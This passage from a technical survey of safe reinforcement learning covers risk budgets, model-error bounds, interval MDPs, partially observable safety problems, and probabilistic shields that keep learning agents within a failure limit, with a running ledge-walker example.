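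This may be acceptable if failure means an office that is slightly too warm. It makes no sense for an aircraft, because saving fuel has no value if the aircraft crashes. The paper therefore minimises only the cost of trajectories that succeed. Under this objective, always trying is also optimal in the one-step example, and it succeeds half the time.

This objective depends on the history, since a failure at the last step cancels all earlier costs. The paper extends the state to record the cost so far and whether the trajectory has failed. At the end, the controller decides whether the trajectory counts towards both the cost and the required probability of success. It never counts a failed trajectory. It may leave out a high-cost success, because otherwise it could do better by making that trajectory fail.

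The experiments use a simulated robot that has to reach a target within 15 steps, with a probability of at least 0.6, while using as little speed as possible. The table gives the average cost for four layouts of obstacles:

| Layout | Successful runs, standard method | Successful runs, new method | Failed runs, standard method | Failed runs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
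| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

The robot hardly moves in the standard method's failed runs, so they incur almost no cost. With the new method, it fails while trying to pass close to obstacles, but when it gets past them, the closer route lowers the cost of the run.

The algorithm again uses a multiplier, here as a reward for success. In the layout with a slit, raising the multiplier from 16 to 18 increases the success rate from 0.47 to 0.64, and raising it to 20 increases the rate to 0.96. To meet a required success rate between two such values, the algorithm mixes two policies.

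The extra variable for accumulated cost makes the grid 225 times larger, giving 562,500 points for a robot with only two position coordinates. Dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of the multiplier. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes where the paper reports times, and it gave worse results in three of the four layouts.

### Replacing the budget with local tests

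Another approach avoids extra state variables by replacing the budget with a test in each state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy that is known to meet the budget. They look for a function L that is non-negative, is at most d at the starting state, and satisfies this test under the baseline:

c(x) + E[L(next state) | x] ≤ L(x)

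Any other policy that passes the test in every state also meets the budget. The argument is the same as for supermartingale certificates, except that costs accumulate at each step. If L is the baseline's expected future cost, the test may allow little improvement over the baseline. Chow and colleagues therefore add a small artificial cost to each step, which spreads the unused part of the budget over the episode.

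Suppose an episode in the ledge example lasts 100 steps, the budget is a 10 percent chance of falling, and the baseline always stays on flat ground. The baseline uses none of the budget, so spreading it evenly gives 0.001 per step. A trip uses about 0.053, so the walker may go with probability at most 0.019 at each step, except near the end, when the limit is higher because there is less time left to fall. The test therefore doesn't let the walker go on the first step with probability 1, although a single trip would fit within the budget.

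The paper proves that the permitted policies include an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to it. With the numbers above, the probability of "go" under the baseline and the optimal policy could differ by at most 5 in a million in any state. An optimal policy may still be permitted when this condition fails, but a condition this strict gives little assurance in practice.

In their experiments on a two-dimensional planning task, Chow and colleagues report that their Lyapunov method balanced performance and constraint satisfaction better than the methods they compared it with. The later comparison by Sootla and colleagues doesn't include the Lyapunov method, so it offers no evidence on how that method performs against the ones they tested. They class it among methods that rely on strong prior assumptions, such as having a safe policy to start from.

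Wisniewski and Bujorianu propose an even simpler test for reach-avoid problems. In every state, the chance of entering the unsafe set at the next step must be at most q times the chance of entering the target. If q = p/(1 − p), the process reaches the unsafe set before the target with probability at most p. The controller can then use an ordinary Bellman equation restricted to the actions that pass the test.

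The paper's lemma states the converse, which is false. If flat ground is the target, a walker on the ledge may fall at the next step but cannot reach the target, so the test fails for every q, even though the cautious policy reaches flat ground from the slope about 95 percent of the time.

### Choosing between a budget and a state constraint

The main argument for budgets is that they still work when the viability kernel is empty and some risk is unavoidable. They also suit costs that add up, such as wear across a large fleet, where a company may care more about the average than about any one machine. For a known finite model, a linear programme finds the best trade-off exactly.

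Supporters of state constraints object that a cost budget is an average, so a policy can meet it by being safe from some starting positions and unsafe from others, as in the double-pendulum experiment. If the policy must stay in the viability kernel, the requirement applies to every trajectory, and safe behaviour in one cannot offset a failure in another. *Safe Value Functions* points out that the problem is then an ordinary MDP inside the kernel. It has a deterministic optimal policy that does not depend on where the process started, so Haviv's difficulty does not arise.

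The state constraint is therefore the better choice when the kernel is large enough for the task and the designer knows which transitions are possible. Otherwise, the requirement has to be stated as a probability. The designer should then count the first failure without discounting, over a stated horizon, and let the policy depend on the remaining risk or some other record of the past.

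## How much error in the model or in observation can a guarantee survive?

The guarantees in earlier sections hold if the model's transition probabilities are exactly right and the controller always knows the current state. In practice, engineers estimate probabilities from data, round continuous states to a grid and rely on imperfect sensors. Over a fixed horizon, small errors in the model can reduce a guarantee by at most an amount that the engineer can calculate.

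### The loss from a wrong kernel

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the next-state distributions under the true transition kernel P and the model Q are within total variation distance δ of each other. Then, for any policy, the probabilities of staying safe for N steps under P and Q differ by at most Nδ.

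The proof works backwards from the horizon. Fix a Markov policy, and let Vₖ(x) be the probability of staying safe from time k to time N under P, and V′ₖ(x) the same probability under Q. At the horizon, the two are equal. In a safe state at an earlier time k, their difference is at most:

|E_P[Vₖ₊₁] − E_Q[Vₖ₊₁]| + E_Q|Vₖ₊₁ − V′ₖ₊₁|

The first term is the difference between the averages of one function under two distributions. The function lies between 0 and 1, so this term is at most δ. The second term is at most the largest difference at time k + 1. Each step therefore adds at most δ, and the total after N steps is at most Nδ. The highest safety probabilities also differ by at most Nδ, because changing the value of each action by no more than a given amount cannot change the maximum by more than that amount.

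With δ = 0.001 and N = 100 steps, the loss is at most 0.1, so a policy that stays safe with probability 0.97 in the model stays safe with probability at least 0.87 in reality. At 1,000 steps, Nδ reaches 1 and the bound gives no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a slightly sharper bound of 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. If both processes run side by side, they can be made to move to the same state at each step with probability at least 1 − δ, so they stay together for all N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ. No general bound can be smaller, because the earlier leak of 0.001 per step on flat ground, which lowered the 100-step safety probability from 1 to 0.905, causes exactly the loss that the formula allows.

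The loss is usually much smaller, as *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) points out for similar bounds in continuous time. Such bounds assume the largest possible error at every step, even after the outcome is settled. Suppose "return" slips onto the ledge with probability 0.109, not 0.1 as in the model. Over 100 steps, the sharper bound allows a difference of about 0.6, but the cautious walker's chance of falling from the slope rises by only 0.005, because the walker soon reaches flat ground, where the model is correct. A more careful version of the proof gives a bound of δ times the expected number of visits to states where the model is wrong. The cautious walker visits the slope 1.05 times on average, so this bound is 0.0095.

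### Replacing a continuous space with a grid

A grid is one source of model error. In *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, Abate, Katoen and colleagues divide the safe set into cells and choose a representative point in each. The grid model treats every state in a cell as if it were at that point, so its probability of moving from one cell to another is the true probability of landing in the second cell from the first cell's representative point. A single absorbing state represents everything outside the safe set.

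The error bound requires the safe set to be compact and the next-state density to be Lipschitz in the present state. This means that, for some constant h, moving the present state by a distance r changes the density by at most hr at every point of the safe set. The condition rules out systems in which some variables have no noise, because the next state then has no density. It also rules out the process that multiplies its state by a normal draw, because the density changes arbitrarily fast as the present state approaches zero.

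Let Δ be the largest distance between two points in the same cell. For a process without a controller, Abate, Katoen and colleagues prove that:

|true safety probability − grid safety probability| ≤ NKΔ

For a system with a single mode of operation, K is h times the volume of the safe set. For a system that switches between m modes, K = mh₁ + λ(h₂ + (m − 1)h₃), where λ is the largest volume of the safe set in any mode. The constant h₁ limits how quickly the switching probabilities can change, h₂ limits how quickly the density without a switch can change, and h₃ does the same for the density after a switch.

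The proof resembles the one for Nδ. Within the safe set, moving the starting point by a distance r changes the safety probability by at most Kr. Replacing a state with its cell's representative point therefore changes that probability by at most KΔ, and this happens at each of the N steps. The argument extends to a controller with finitely many actions if the same constants hold for every action.

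For example, suppose each step halves the state and adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.2, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. Then K is about 6, and the bound requires about 12,000 cells to keep the error below 0.1 over 100 steps. At the same spacing, a square needs about 146 million cells and a cube 1.8 trillion. The error grows linearly with the horizon N, so doubling N means halving the cell width, which multiplies the number of cells by 2 in one dimension and by 64 in six.

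The bound overstates the number of cells needed because it multiplies the density's steepest slope by the whole volume of the safe set, although the density is that steep only in a small region. Directly calculating the total variation distance reduces this number to about 2,000 in the one-dimensional example.

Bian and Abate test their bound on a model of rain and humidity at a holiday resort. With humidity divided into 1,000 cells, they compute a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three. They state that the error is at most 0.003, although their theorem on cell size guarantees only 0.006. The exact probability is 0.365845, so the actual error is about 0.0004.

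A designer can allow for the error by adding its bound to the required safety probability. If the error is at most 0.02 and the required probability is 0.95, the designer keeps the cells whose computed probability is at least 0.97. Every state in these cells then meets the requirement, and the set includes every state whose true probability is at least 0.99.

Merging similar states also needs a strict definition of "similar". Bian and Abate describe a weaker definition from earlier work that gives wrong results within two steps. For example, suppose there are 101 states numbered from 0 to 100, and state k leads to failure at the next step with probability k/100. Neighbouring states differ by only 0.01, so the weaker test links all of them into one group. It therefore treats a process that moves to state 0 as similar to one that moves to state 100, even though the first never fails and the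 second always does.

#### Adaptive grids

A uniform grid has to be fine enough for the part of the state space that needs the smallest cells. Cells have to be small where noise is weak, because the density is steep there, but larger cells may be enough elsewhere. *FAUST²* (2014) can build either a uniform grid from one global Lipschitz constant or an adaptive grid from local constants. *StocHy* (2019) can start with a coarse grid and split the cells with the largest local errors until the total error meets a target.

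*Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) uses the results of each verification round to choose which states to split next. After each round, some states provably meet the requirement, some provably fail it, and the rest are undecided. Using these results avoids adding cells where the answer is already clear.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

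Subtracting Nδ from a computed probability treats every state as equally uncertain. An interval MDP instead gives each transition its own lower and upper limit, and the recursion uses the worst distribution within those limits:

Vₖ(x) = I(x) × max over actions u of min over permitted p of Σ_y p(y) Vₖ₊₁(y)

A computer can find the worst distribution without a general optimisation routine. It first gives every next state its minimum probability. It then distributes the remaining probability in order of increasing value, starting with the lowest-valued state and raising each to its maximum probability before moving to the one after it.

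In the ledge example, suppose "return" slips onto the ledge with probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and the chance of falling from the ledge is between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case for "return" starts from the lower limits, 0.85 for flat and 0.05 for the ledge, and assigns the remaining 0.1 to the ledge because its value is lower. Over four steps from the slope, the recursion guarantees a safety probability of 0.905, compared with 0.9475 under the original probabilities. The Nδ bound with δ = 0.1 would guarantee only about 0.55.

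The recursion lets the worst distribution change each time the process visits a state. If the true kernel is fixed, the resulting guarantee may be too low, but never too high. With no time limit, any positive upper bound on the probability of falling from flat ground reduces the guarantee to zero, for the same reason as the small leak in an earlier section.

### Estimating the intervals from samples

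Suppose a walker tries "return" 1,000 times and slips 100 times. The Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for binomial data, gives a 99 percent confidence interval of about 0.077 to 0.127 for the probability of slipping.

If a walker takes 1,000 steps on flat ground without falling, the interval for the leak runs from 0 to 0.0053. This guarantees only a 0.59 probability of staying safe over the next 100 steps. Raising that probability to 0.99 would take about 53,000 steps without a fall.

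#### Unknown noise

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) applies intervals to linear systems with known dynamics and unknown noise. Each action in the model has a target point, usually the centre of a region. An action is available in a region only if the controller can aim for its target point from every state there. The next state is then the target point plus noise, wherever in the region the process started, so the grid adds no error to the transition probabilities.

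One method samples the noise, counts how many samples would put the next state in each region, and turns the counts into intervals for the probability of reaching each one. If the resulting guarantee is too weak, the method doubles the number of samples and repeats the process.

In a test of the method, a simulated drone has to reach a goal within 64 time steps without hitting an obstacle, with a probability of at least 0.75. The drone's state has three position variables and three velocity variables, and the model has 25,515 regions and 9 to 24 million transitions. With 3,200 or more samples, the method guarantees the required probability. The drone takes a short, narrow route in low turbulence and a longer, safer one in high turbulence.

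Badings and colleagues also built an ordinary MDP that treats the observed frequencies as exact. In 10,000 simulated flights per controller, the controllers from this model succeeded much less often than the model had predicted, because an optimiser tends to select actions whose risks the samples underestimate. The controllers from the interval model succeeded at least as often as guaranteed.

#### What the confidence means

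The drone's guarantee involves two probabilities. The 0.75 means that at least three in four flights should succeed. The confidence level, 99 percent in this experiment, means that if engineers repeated the whole sampling procedure many times, at least 99 percent of the sample sets would give an interval that contains the true probability. An unlucky sample set can still produce a wrong guarantee, and the calculation would not reveal it.

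The theorem in the 2021 paper gives 99 percent confidence in the probability interval for each transition separately. The drone's guarantee relies on many intervals, and the chance that at least one is wrong can be far above 1 percent. The method also treats a region as unreachable if no sample lands there, although with 3,200 samples the probability of landing there could be as high as about 0.4 percent under the theorem. The simulations support the computed guarantees, but the theorem alone does not give 99 percent confidence in the policy.

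Boole's inequality closes the first gap. The engineer can be 99 percent confident in a million intervals at once by allowing each an error probability of one in 100 million. For a transition that never occurs in the data, reaching the same upper limit then takes only about 3.6 times as many samples as it would for a single interval at 99 percent confidence.

#### Unknown dynamics

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses this correction when the dynamics are unknown. The tool needs a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics and a simulator that can start from any state. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) also provides guarantees from a black-box simulator. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers linear systems with unknown noise and nonlinear systems with unknown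 dynamics.

The constant L lets one sample provide information about a whole cell. If two simulator runs with the same noise start a distance r apart, they land within Lr of each other. DARSY therefore draws a ball around each observed landing point, large enough to contain the landing points of all starts in the cell under the same noise. Balls that lie entirely inside a target region count towards its lower limit, and balls that touch the region count towards its upper limit.

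Even a region with no observations has a positive upper limit on its probability, so if the model included all such regions, the worst distribution could put a little probability on every bad region on the grid. To avoid this, DARSY uses a small first batch of samples to choose the likely next regions and an independent second batch to calculate the intervals. It counts any move outside the chosen regions as a failure, so the guarantee can only be too low.

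Separate intervals can still overstate the danger. Suppose none of 1,000 samples lands in any of ten bad regions. If each region's probability has an upper limit of 0.0053, the worst-case distribution could give them a total of 0.053. Treating the ten regions as one block lowers the limit on their total to 0.0053. DARSY can add such limits on blocks. Gracia and Lahijanian prove in *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) that two related models, which also group next states into clusters, give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs on the same partition.

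These guarantees depend on L. If L is too small, the balls are too small and the stated confidence is wrong. The *DARSY* paper notes that estimating L reliably from data alone requires further assumptions about smoothness. The method also needs many samples. The tool's pendulum example has 40,000 cells and three actions, so it needs samples for 120,000 cell-action pairs. A simulator can supply them, but collecting them on a real machine may be dangerous, a problem the next section discusses.

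### A disturbance that plays against the controller

The interval recursion is a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent chooses the worst permitted distribution. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, study a more general game for systems with continuous states. At each step, the controller picks an action a, the opponent sees it and picks a disturbance d, and the next state depends on both as well as on chance. For safety, the recursion is:

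Vₖ(x) = I(x) × sup over a of inf over d of E[Vₖ₊₁(next state) | x, a, d]

The opponent may represent a disturbance with unknown probabilities, or another agent with unclear intentions, such as a second aircraft on a possible collision course.

In one mode of their introductory example, each step doubles the state and then adds the control, the disturbance and uniform noise, all between −1 and 1. Suppose the safe set runs from −2 to 2 and the state is 0.75. The best control is −1, and the worst disturbance is then 1. The next state lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so it is safe with probability 0.75. Without the disturbance, it would certainly be safe.

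Ding and colleagues assume that both sets of inputs are compact and that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the inputs, but not necessarily with the state. They prove that a deterministic policy is then optimal for the controller. This result depends on the opponent seeing the controller's choice before acting. Suppose the controller must go left or right and the opponent can block one side. An opponent who sees the choice can always block it, so tossing a coin doesn't help. If both choose at the same time, a coin toss gives the controller a 50 percent chance of getting through.

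### When the controller cannot see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the controller receives measurements that depend on the state but may not identify it. The controller usually works instead with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states that it updates by Bayes' rule after every action and measurement. The controller always knows the belief, so dynamic programming can use it as the state.

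Suppose a walker in fog has to step off a narrow ridge with a path on one side and a drop on the other. The path is equally likely to be on either side. An instrument indicates the correct side with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent across readings. The first reading involves no risk, but waiting for each further reading carries a 1 percent risk of falling.

Stepping off after one reading succeeds with probability 0.9, while waiting until one side is ahead by two readings succeeds with probability about 0.974. By waiting, the walker accepts a small risk now to make a better choice later. A controller designed as if the state were known would never do this, and its calculated probability of success would be one. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, likewise warn that wrongly assuming perfect knowledge of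 the state can lead to an overestimate of safety.

They also show that the ordinary belief is not always enough for safety problems, because it gives the probability of each current state but not the probability that the past was safe. Suppose a room's temperature is now either 18 or 21°C, and 18°C would mean that the room had been too cold earlier. If it is 18°C, the trajectory has already failed and no action can change that, so the controller should choose the action that suits 21°C.

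Lesser and Oishi therefore use a function σ that combines the current state with the event that all earlier states were safe. In a finite model with safe set A, action u and new measurement z, the update is:

σₖ₊₁(y) = P(z | y) Σ_x P(y | x, u) σₖ(x), with the sum over x in A

This update sums over only the safe states, whereas Bayes' rule would sum over all states, so trajectories that have been unsafe drop out. The value at the horizon is the sum of σ over the safe states. At each earlier step, the controller picks the action with the highest total value over all possible measurements. Lesser and Oishi prove that this recursion gives the highest safety probability and an optimal policy for the original problem. Adding the safety flag from the first section to the state gives the same result. If failure is permanent, the ordinary belief is enough, because a process that is safe now has always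 been safe.

For continuous states, the theorem does not yet give a practical algorithm, because the recursion needs a value for every possible function σ. Even for one heated room with normally distributed noise, restricting the calculation to the safe set makes σ non-normal, so a mean and variance are not enough to describe it. Lesser and Oishi suggest approximations but do not test any.

### What an algorithm can decide

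For a finite POMDP and a fixed horizon, an algorithm can compute the highest safety probability, since there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. Without a time limit, the answer depends on the question:

| Question about a finite POMDP with no time limit | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can some policy stay safe forever with probability one? | Yes, in exponential time |
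| Can some policy stay safe forever with positive probability? | Yes, in exponential time |
| Can some policy reach a target with probability one? | Yes, in exponential time |
| Can policies reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to one? | No |

The first three problems are EXPTIME-complete, according to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), so they can be solved in exponential time, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) treats the first result as classical and uses it to prove that another problem is hard.

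To answer the first question, we only need to know which states the process might be in, not how likely each one is, so we can run the removal algorithm for the viability kernel on sets of states instead of single states. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets, or about a million for 20 states. A set survives a round only if one action is safe for all its members. The walker on the ridge has a safe step in each arrangement, but no single step is safe in both.

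*Revelations* (2024) proves that if policies can stay safe forever with probability arbitrarily close to one, some policy does so with probability exactly one. If no policy is certain to stay safe, every policy has a path to failure shorter than 2ⁿ steps. Each step on that path has at least some fixed positive probability, so the chance of failure cannot be arbitrarily small.

Reaching a target is different. If further readings carried no risk, the walker on the ridge could wait for a larger lead and find the path with probability as close to one as desired, but never exactly one. *Revelations* cites a 2010 proof by Gimbert and Oualhadj that no algorithm can decide in general whether a target can be reached with probability arbitrarily close to one.

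*Revealing POMDPs* (2025) reports that computing the best probability is also undecidable for parity objectives, a broad class of long-run requirements that includes safety and reachability. It remains undecidable even when policies are limited to finite memory. But for POMDPs whose measurements keep revealing the exact state, the paper gives an exponential-time method for one such problem, reaching a chosen set of beliefs.

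## Can an agent stay safe while it is still learning?

The sampling methods in the previous section work best with a simulator, where failures do no harm. A reinforcement learning agent on a real machine collects its data by acting, so it may fail before it has learned which actions are dangerous.

Without prior knowledge, no learning method can guarantee that an agent stays safe while it learns. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, left and right. In one environment, left is fatal and right is harmless, and in another the reverse is true. The agent has no data to tell the two environments apart before its first choice, so any algorithm chooses left with the same probability q in both. It fails with probability q in the first and 1 − q in the second, so its probability of failure is at least 0.5 in one of them.

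If the agent also has a third action, "wait", that it knows to be safe, it can survive forever by always waiting, but it will never find out which of the other two actions is harmless. To learn more without risk, it needs knowledge that links what it can safely observe to what it has not yet tried.

### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a stronger negative result for agents that must learn to do well in every environment. The environments are more general than MDPs because the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, as long as a computer program can calculate the probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards.

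An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its value approaches with probability one the best value still achievable from its current position. An agent in a trap counts as optimal because no other policy could do better from there.

The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value does not approach 1, so it never secures near-maximal rewards forever. The theorem then states that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or loses access to it, with probability one. The agent has access to an event if two conditions hold:

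- Some recognisable situation occurs infinitely often.
- A fixed plan, carried out from that situation, causes the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed positive probability.

The proof first shows that the agent tries every plan infinitely often. Suppose it tried some plan only five times, although the opportunity kept recurring. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt, after which all rewards are maximal. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so in the second one it would repeatedly pass up maximal rewards and fail to be asymptotically optimal, which is a contradiction. If each attempt at a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero.

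In the ledge example, suppose no reward exceeds 0.5, so the No Heaven assumption holds. A walker that never falls keeps returning to flat ground. From there, the plan "go, then push on" ends in a fall within three steps with probability 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal walker repeats this plan until it falls.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal when its planning horizon is bounded. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker version of their theorem for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

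Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" when destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose all means of destroying itself only by losing many of its abilities. This interpretation is not part of the proof. A railing along the slope would also make falling inaccessible, but most designers would call it a safety measure.

One option is to stop requiring optimality in every environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, may stop exploring when the likely gain is too small. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 at first and may start to give 1 at some unknown time, but has a prior probability of 0.5 of never doing so. Trying the second action is worthwhile at the start, but after it has given 0 at step 100,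 the probability that it will ever give 1 is only 1/103, so the agent does better by not trying it again.

Cohen and colleagues propose another approach, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. This requires a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster, and whose policy is among those that Mentee considers possible.

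### Shields from a known model

Designers often know how a system moves before they know which behaviour earns the most reward. When they do, they can use a safety filter to block dangerous actions from the first step of training. In finite models, this filter is often called a shield.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) traces the classical shield to work by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018. The agent proposes an action, and the shield allows it if the next state is certain to be in the viability kernel. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an action that passes this test. If the agent starts in the kernel, the shield keeps it safe however badly its policy is trained. The shield also never interferes with a policy that is already certain to be safe. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities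 or the rewards.

In the ledge example, this shield permits only "stay" on flat ground, so the agent never fails but also learns nothing about the slope.

A permissive policy allows some risk of failure, up to a set limit. It lists several permitted actions for each state, and any policy that chooses only from these lists stays within the limit. Sebastian Junges and colleagues used such lists for reinforcement learning in 2016. Finding the most permissive lists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Lists that depend only on the state can also be very restrictive, because an action permitted in a state is permitted on every visit. In the ledge example, any limit on lifetime risk below one therefore rules out "go".

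In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed probabilistic shields, which compare actions within each state. For each action, the shield uses the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve after taking it. The shield blocks the action if this probability is more than a set multiple of the safest action's. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any risk. Heck and colleagues also test a version that adds a fixed margin instead of using a ratio. Both versions require the transition probabilities.

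### Ten trips to the slope

Checking one action at a time can allow far more risk than the designer intended. Suppose a shield permits any action after which the best continuation stays safe with probability at least 0.9. On flat ground, it permits "go", because a walker on the slope can avoid ever falling with probability 0.947. On the slope, it permits "return" and blocks "push on", so each trip is as safe as possible.

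But each time the walker gets back to flat ground, the shield applies the same test and permits another trip. The probability of surviving two trips is 0.898, already below 0.9, and for ten trips it is (18/19)¹⁰, or about 0.58. The test assumes that the walker will be as cautious as possible after each action, but the walker keeps taking trips.

The shield therefore has to keep a record of the past. Heck and colleagues prove that when some risk is allowed, even a shield that does this cannot give both guarantees of the classical shield. In their example, the process moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has one harmless action and one that always leads to failure, and the probability of failure may be at most 0.5. A policy can choose the fatal action in either state and stay within the limit, but if it does so in both, it always fails.

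Suppose the process reaches the first state and the agent proposes the fatal action. If the agent would choose the harmless action in the other state, its policy is safe and the shield should not interfere. If it would choose the fatal action there too, the shield must block at least one of the two fatal actions. The shield observes only the state the process has reached, so it cannot distinguish between these policies.

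### Bounding the risk of the whole trajectory

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making the agent commit to risk levels in advance. Their shield adds the remaining risk to the state, as in the earlier section on budgets. With each action, the agent assigns a risk level to each possible next state, and the average of these levels may not exceed the current level. Each state's level must be at least β, an upper bound on that state's lowest achievable probability of failure. In the example with two states, the agent has to divide the limit between them before it knows which one it will reach.

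Any stationary policy in this enlarged model provably fails with probability at most p, where p is the starting risk level. The risk level acts as a supermartingale certificate, so the bound holds whether or not the agent has been trained.

In the ledge example, suppose the walker starts on flat ground with a level of 0.1. It keeps this level when it goes to the slope. Before it returns, it has to assign at least 0.526 to the ledge, because that is the lowest risk of falling from there. This leaves 0.053 for flat ground, which is exactly the risk of one more trip. After the second trip, the level on flat ground is zero and the shield permits only "stay". If the walker crosses the ledge and survives on the first trip, the level is already zero when it gets back. The resulting policy is the one from the section on budgets that makes a second trip only if the first did not cross the ledge.

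If β is exact, the best policy the shield allows is also the best of all policies that meet the limit, including history-dependent ones. If β is slightly too high, the agent loses some reward but remains safe. Ordinary value iteration approaches the failure probability from below, so the method needs an algorithm that also computes upper bounds.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, on a media-streaming task, four grid worlds with bombs or lava, and a version of Pacman. The limits on failure ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. They report that the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. In the four grid worlds, it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1. It learned more slowly than unshielded PPO, especially where the direct path led through lava. CPO and a Lagrangian version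 of PPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every task.

The designer has to know the part of the model that affects safety. In Pacman, this includes the positions of the player and the ghost but not those of the coins, so there are a little over 100,000 states. The limit on the probability of failure applies to each episode separately, so at a limit of 0.01, a thousand training episodes can include ten failures on average.

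#### Shields for agents that do not declare their risk

Heck and colleagues keep the usual arrangement, in which the agent proposes only an action or a probability for each action. Their simplest new shield, called optimistic, adds up the extra risk the agent has taken along its path. It weights each choice by the probability of reaching the point where the agent made it. Once the total would exceed the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions.

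This shield never blocks a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through. Suppose the limit in the ledge example is 0.1 and the walker goes whenever it can. If it returns directly from the first trip, the shield permits a second trip and blocks a third. If it crosses the ledge on the first trip and survives, it is on an unlikely path, so later trips add little to the total and the shield never stops them. The overall probability of falling is about 0.147, which is above the limit. A pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about everything it does not observe, meets the limit. But in the ledge example it permits only "stay", and in the paper's tests it permitted the same actions as the classical shield.

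Heck and colleagues therefore build a third kind of shield from examples. They start with the classical shield and a list of choices the agent has proposed, each with the history that led to it. They add each choice to the shield if the worst policy the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. With a limit of 0.1, this procedure can permit a first trip, and a second trip after a direct return, which together reach the limit.

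The shield can also permit more actions while the agent is running, but only between episodes. In the two-state example, a shield that granted permissions immediately would allow the fatal action in whichever state came up, so the agent would always fail.

The table shows some results for an agent that pursues reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of actions that the shield allows. The failure probabilities for the growing shield come from simulations.

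| Task and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Fixed-margin shield | Growing shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |

In the last two tasks, the fixed-margin shield blocked nothing and left the agent well above the limit. The growing shield met the limit in all three tasks and allowed more actions than the classical shield, except in the corridor with a limit of 0.05, where both allowed only 2 percent. In most tests, about 40,000 steps of data were enough to bring the share of allowed actions close to its highest level. The method requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

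#### Shields without a complete model

Two recent methods replace the model with learned estimates. *ProSh* (2025) also adds a risk level to the state, but it estimates the lowest achievable risk with a learned function, the backup critic. Its formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. *ProSh* suggests adding a risk margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, so that the agent is also safe early in training, when the critic has little data.

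*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) shields whole options, which are sequences of actions the agent carries out as a unit. An existing method estimates the safety of individual actions without a complete model, but looks only one or a few steps ahead. Ascari and colleagues use its estimates to learn the probability that an entire option will finish safely. In navigation tasks, they report considerably safer training than with the existing method, and similar task performance. These results are experimental and do not bound the probability of failure.

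### Expanding a set of safe states

Sometimes the agent knows how it moves but not which states are safe. A rover on Mars may know where each command will take it, but not whether the ground there is too steep. It has to find out without driving onto ground it cannot leave.

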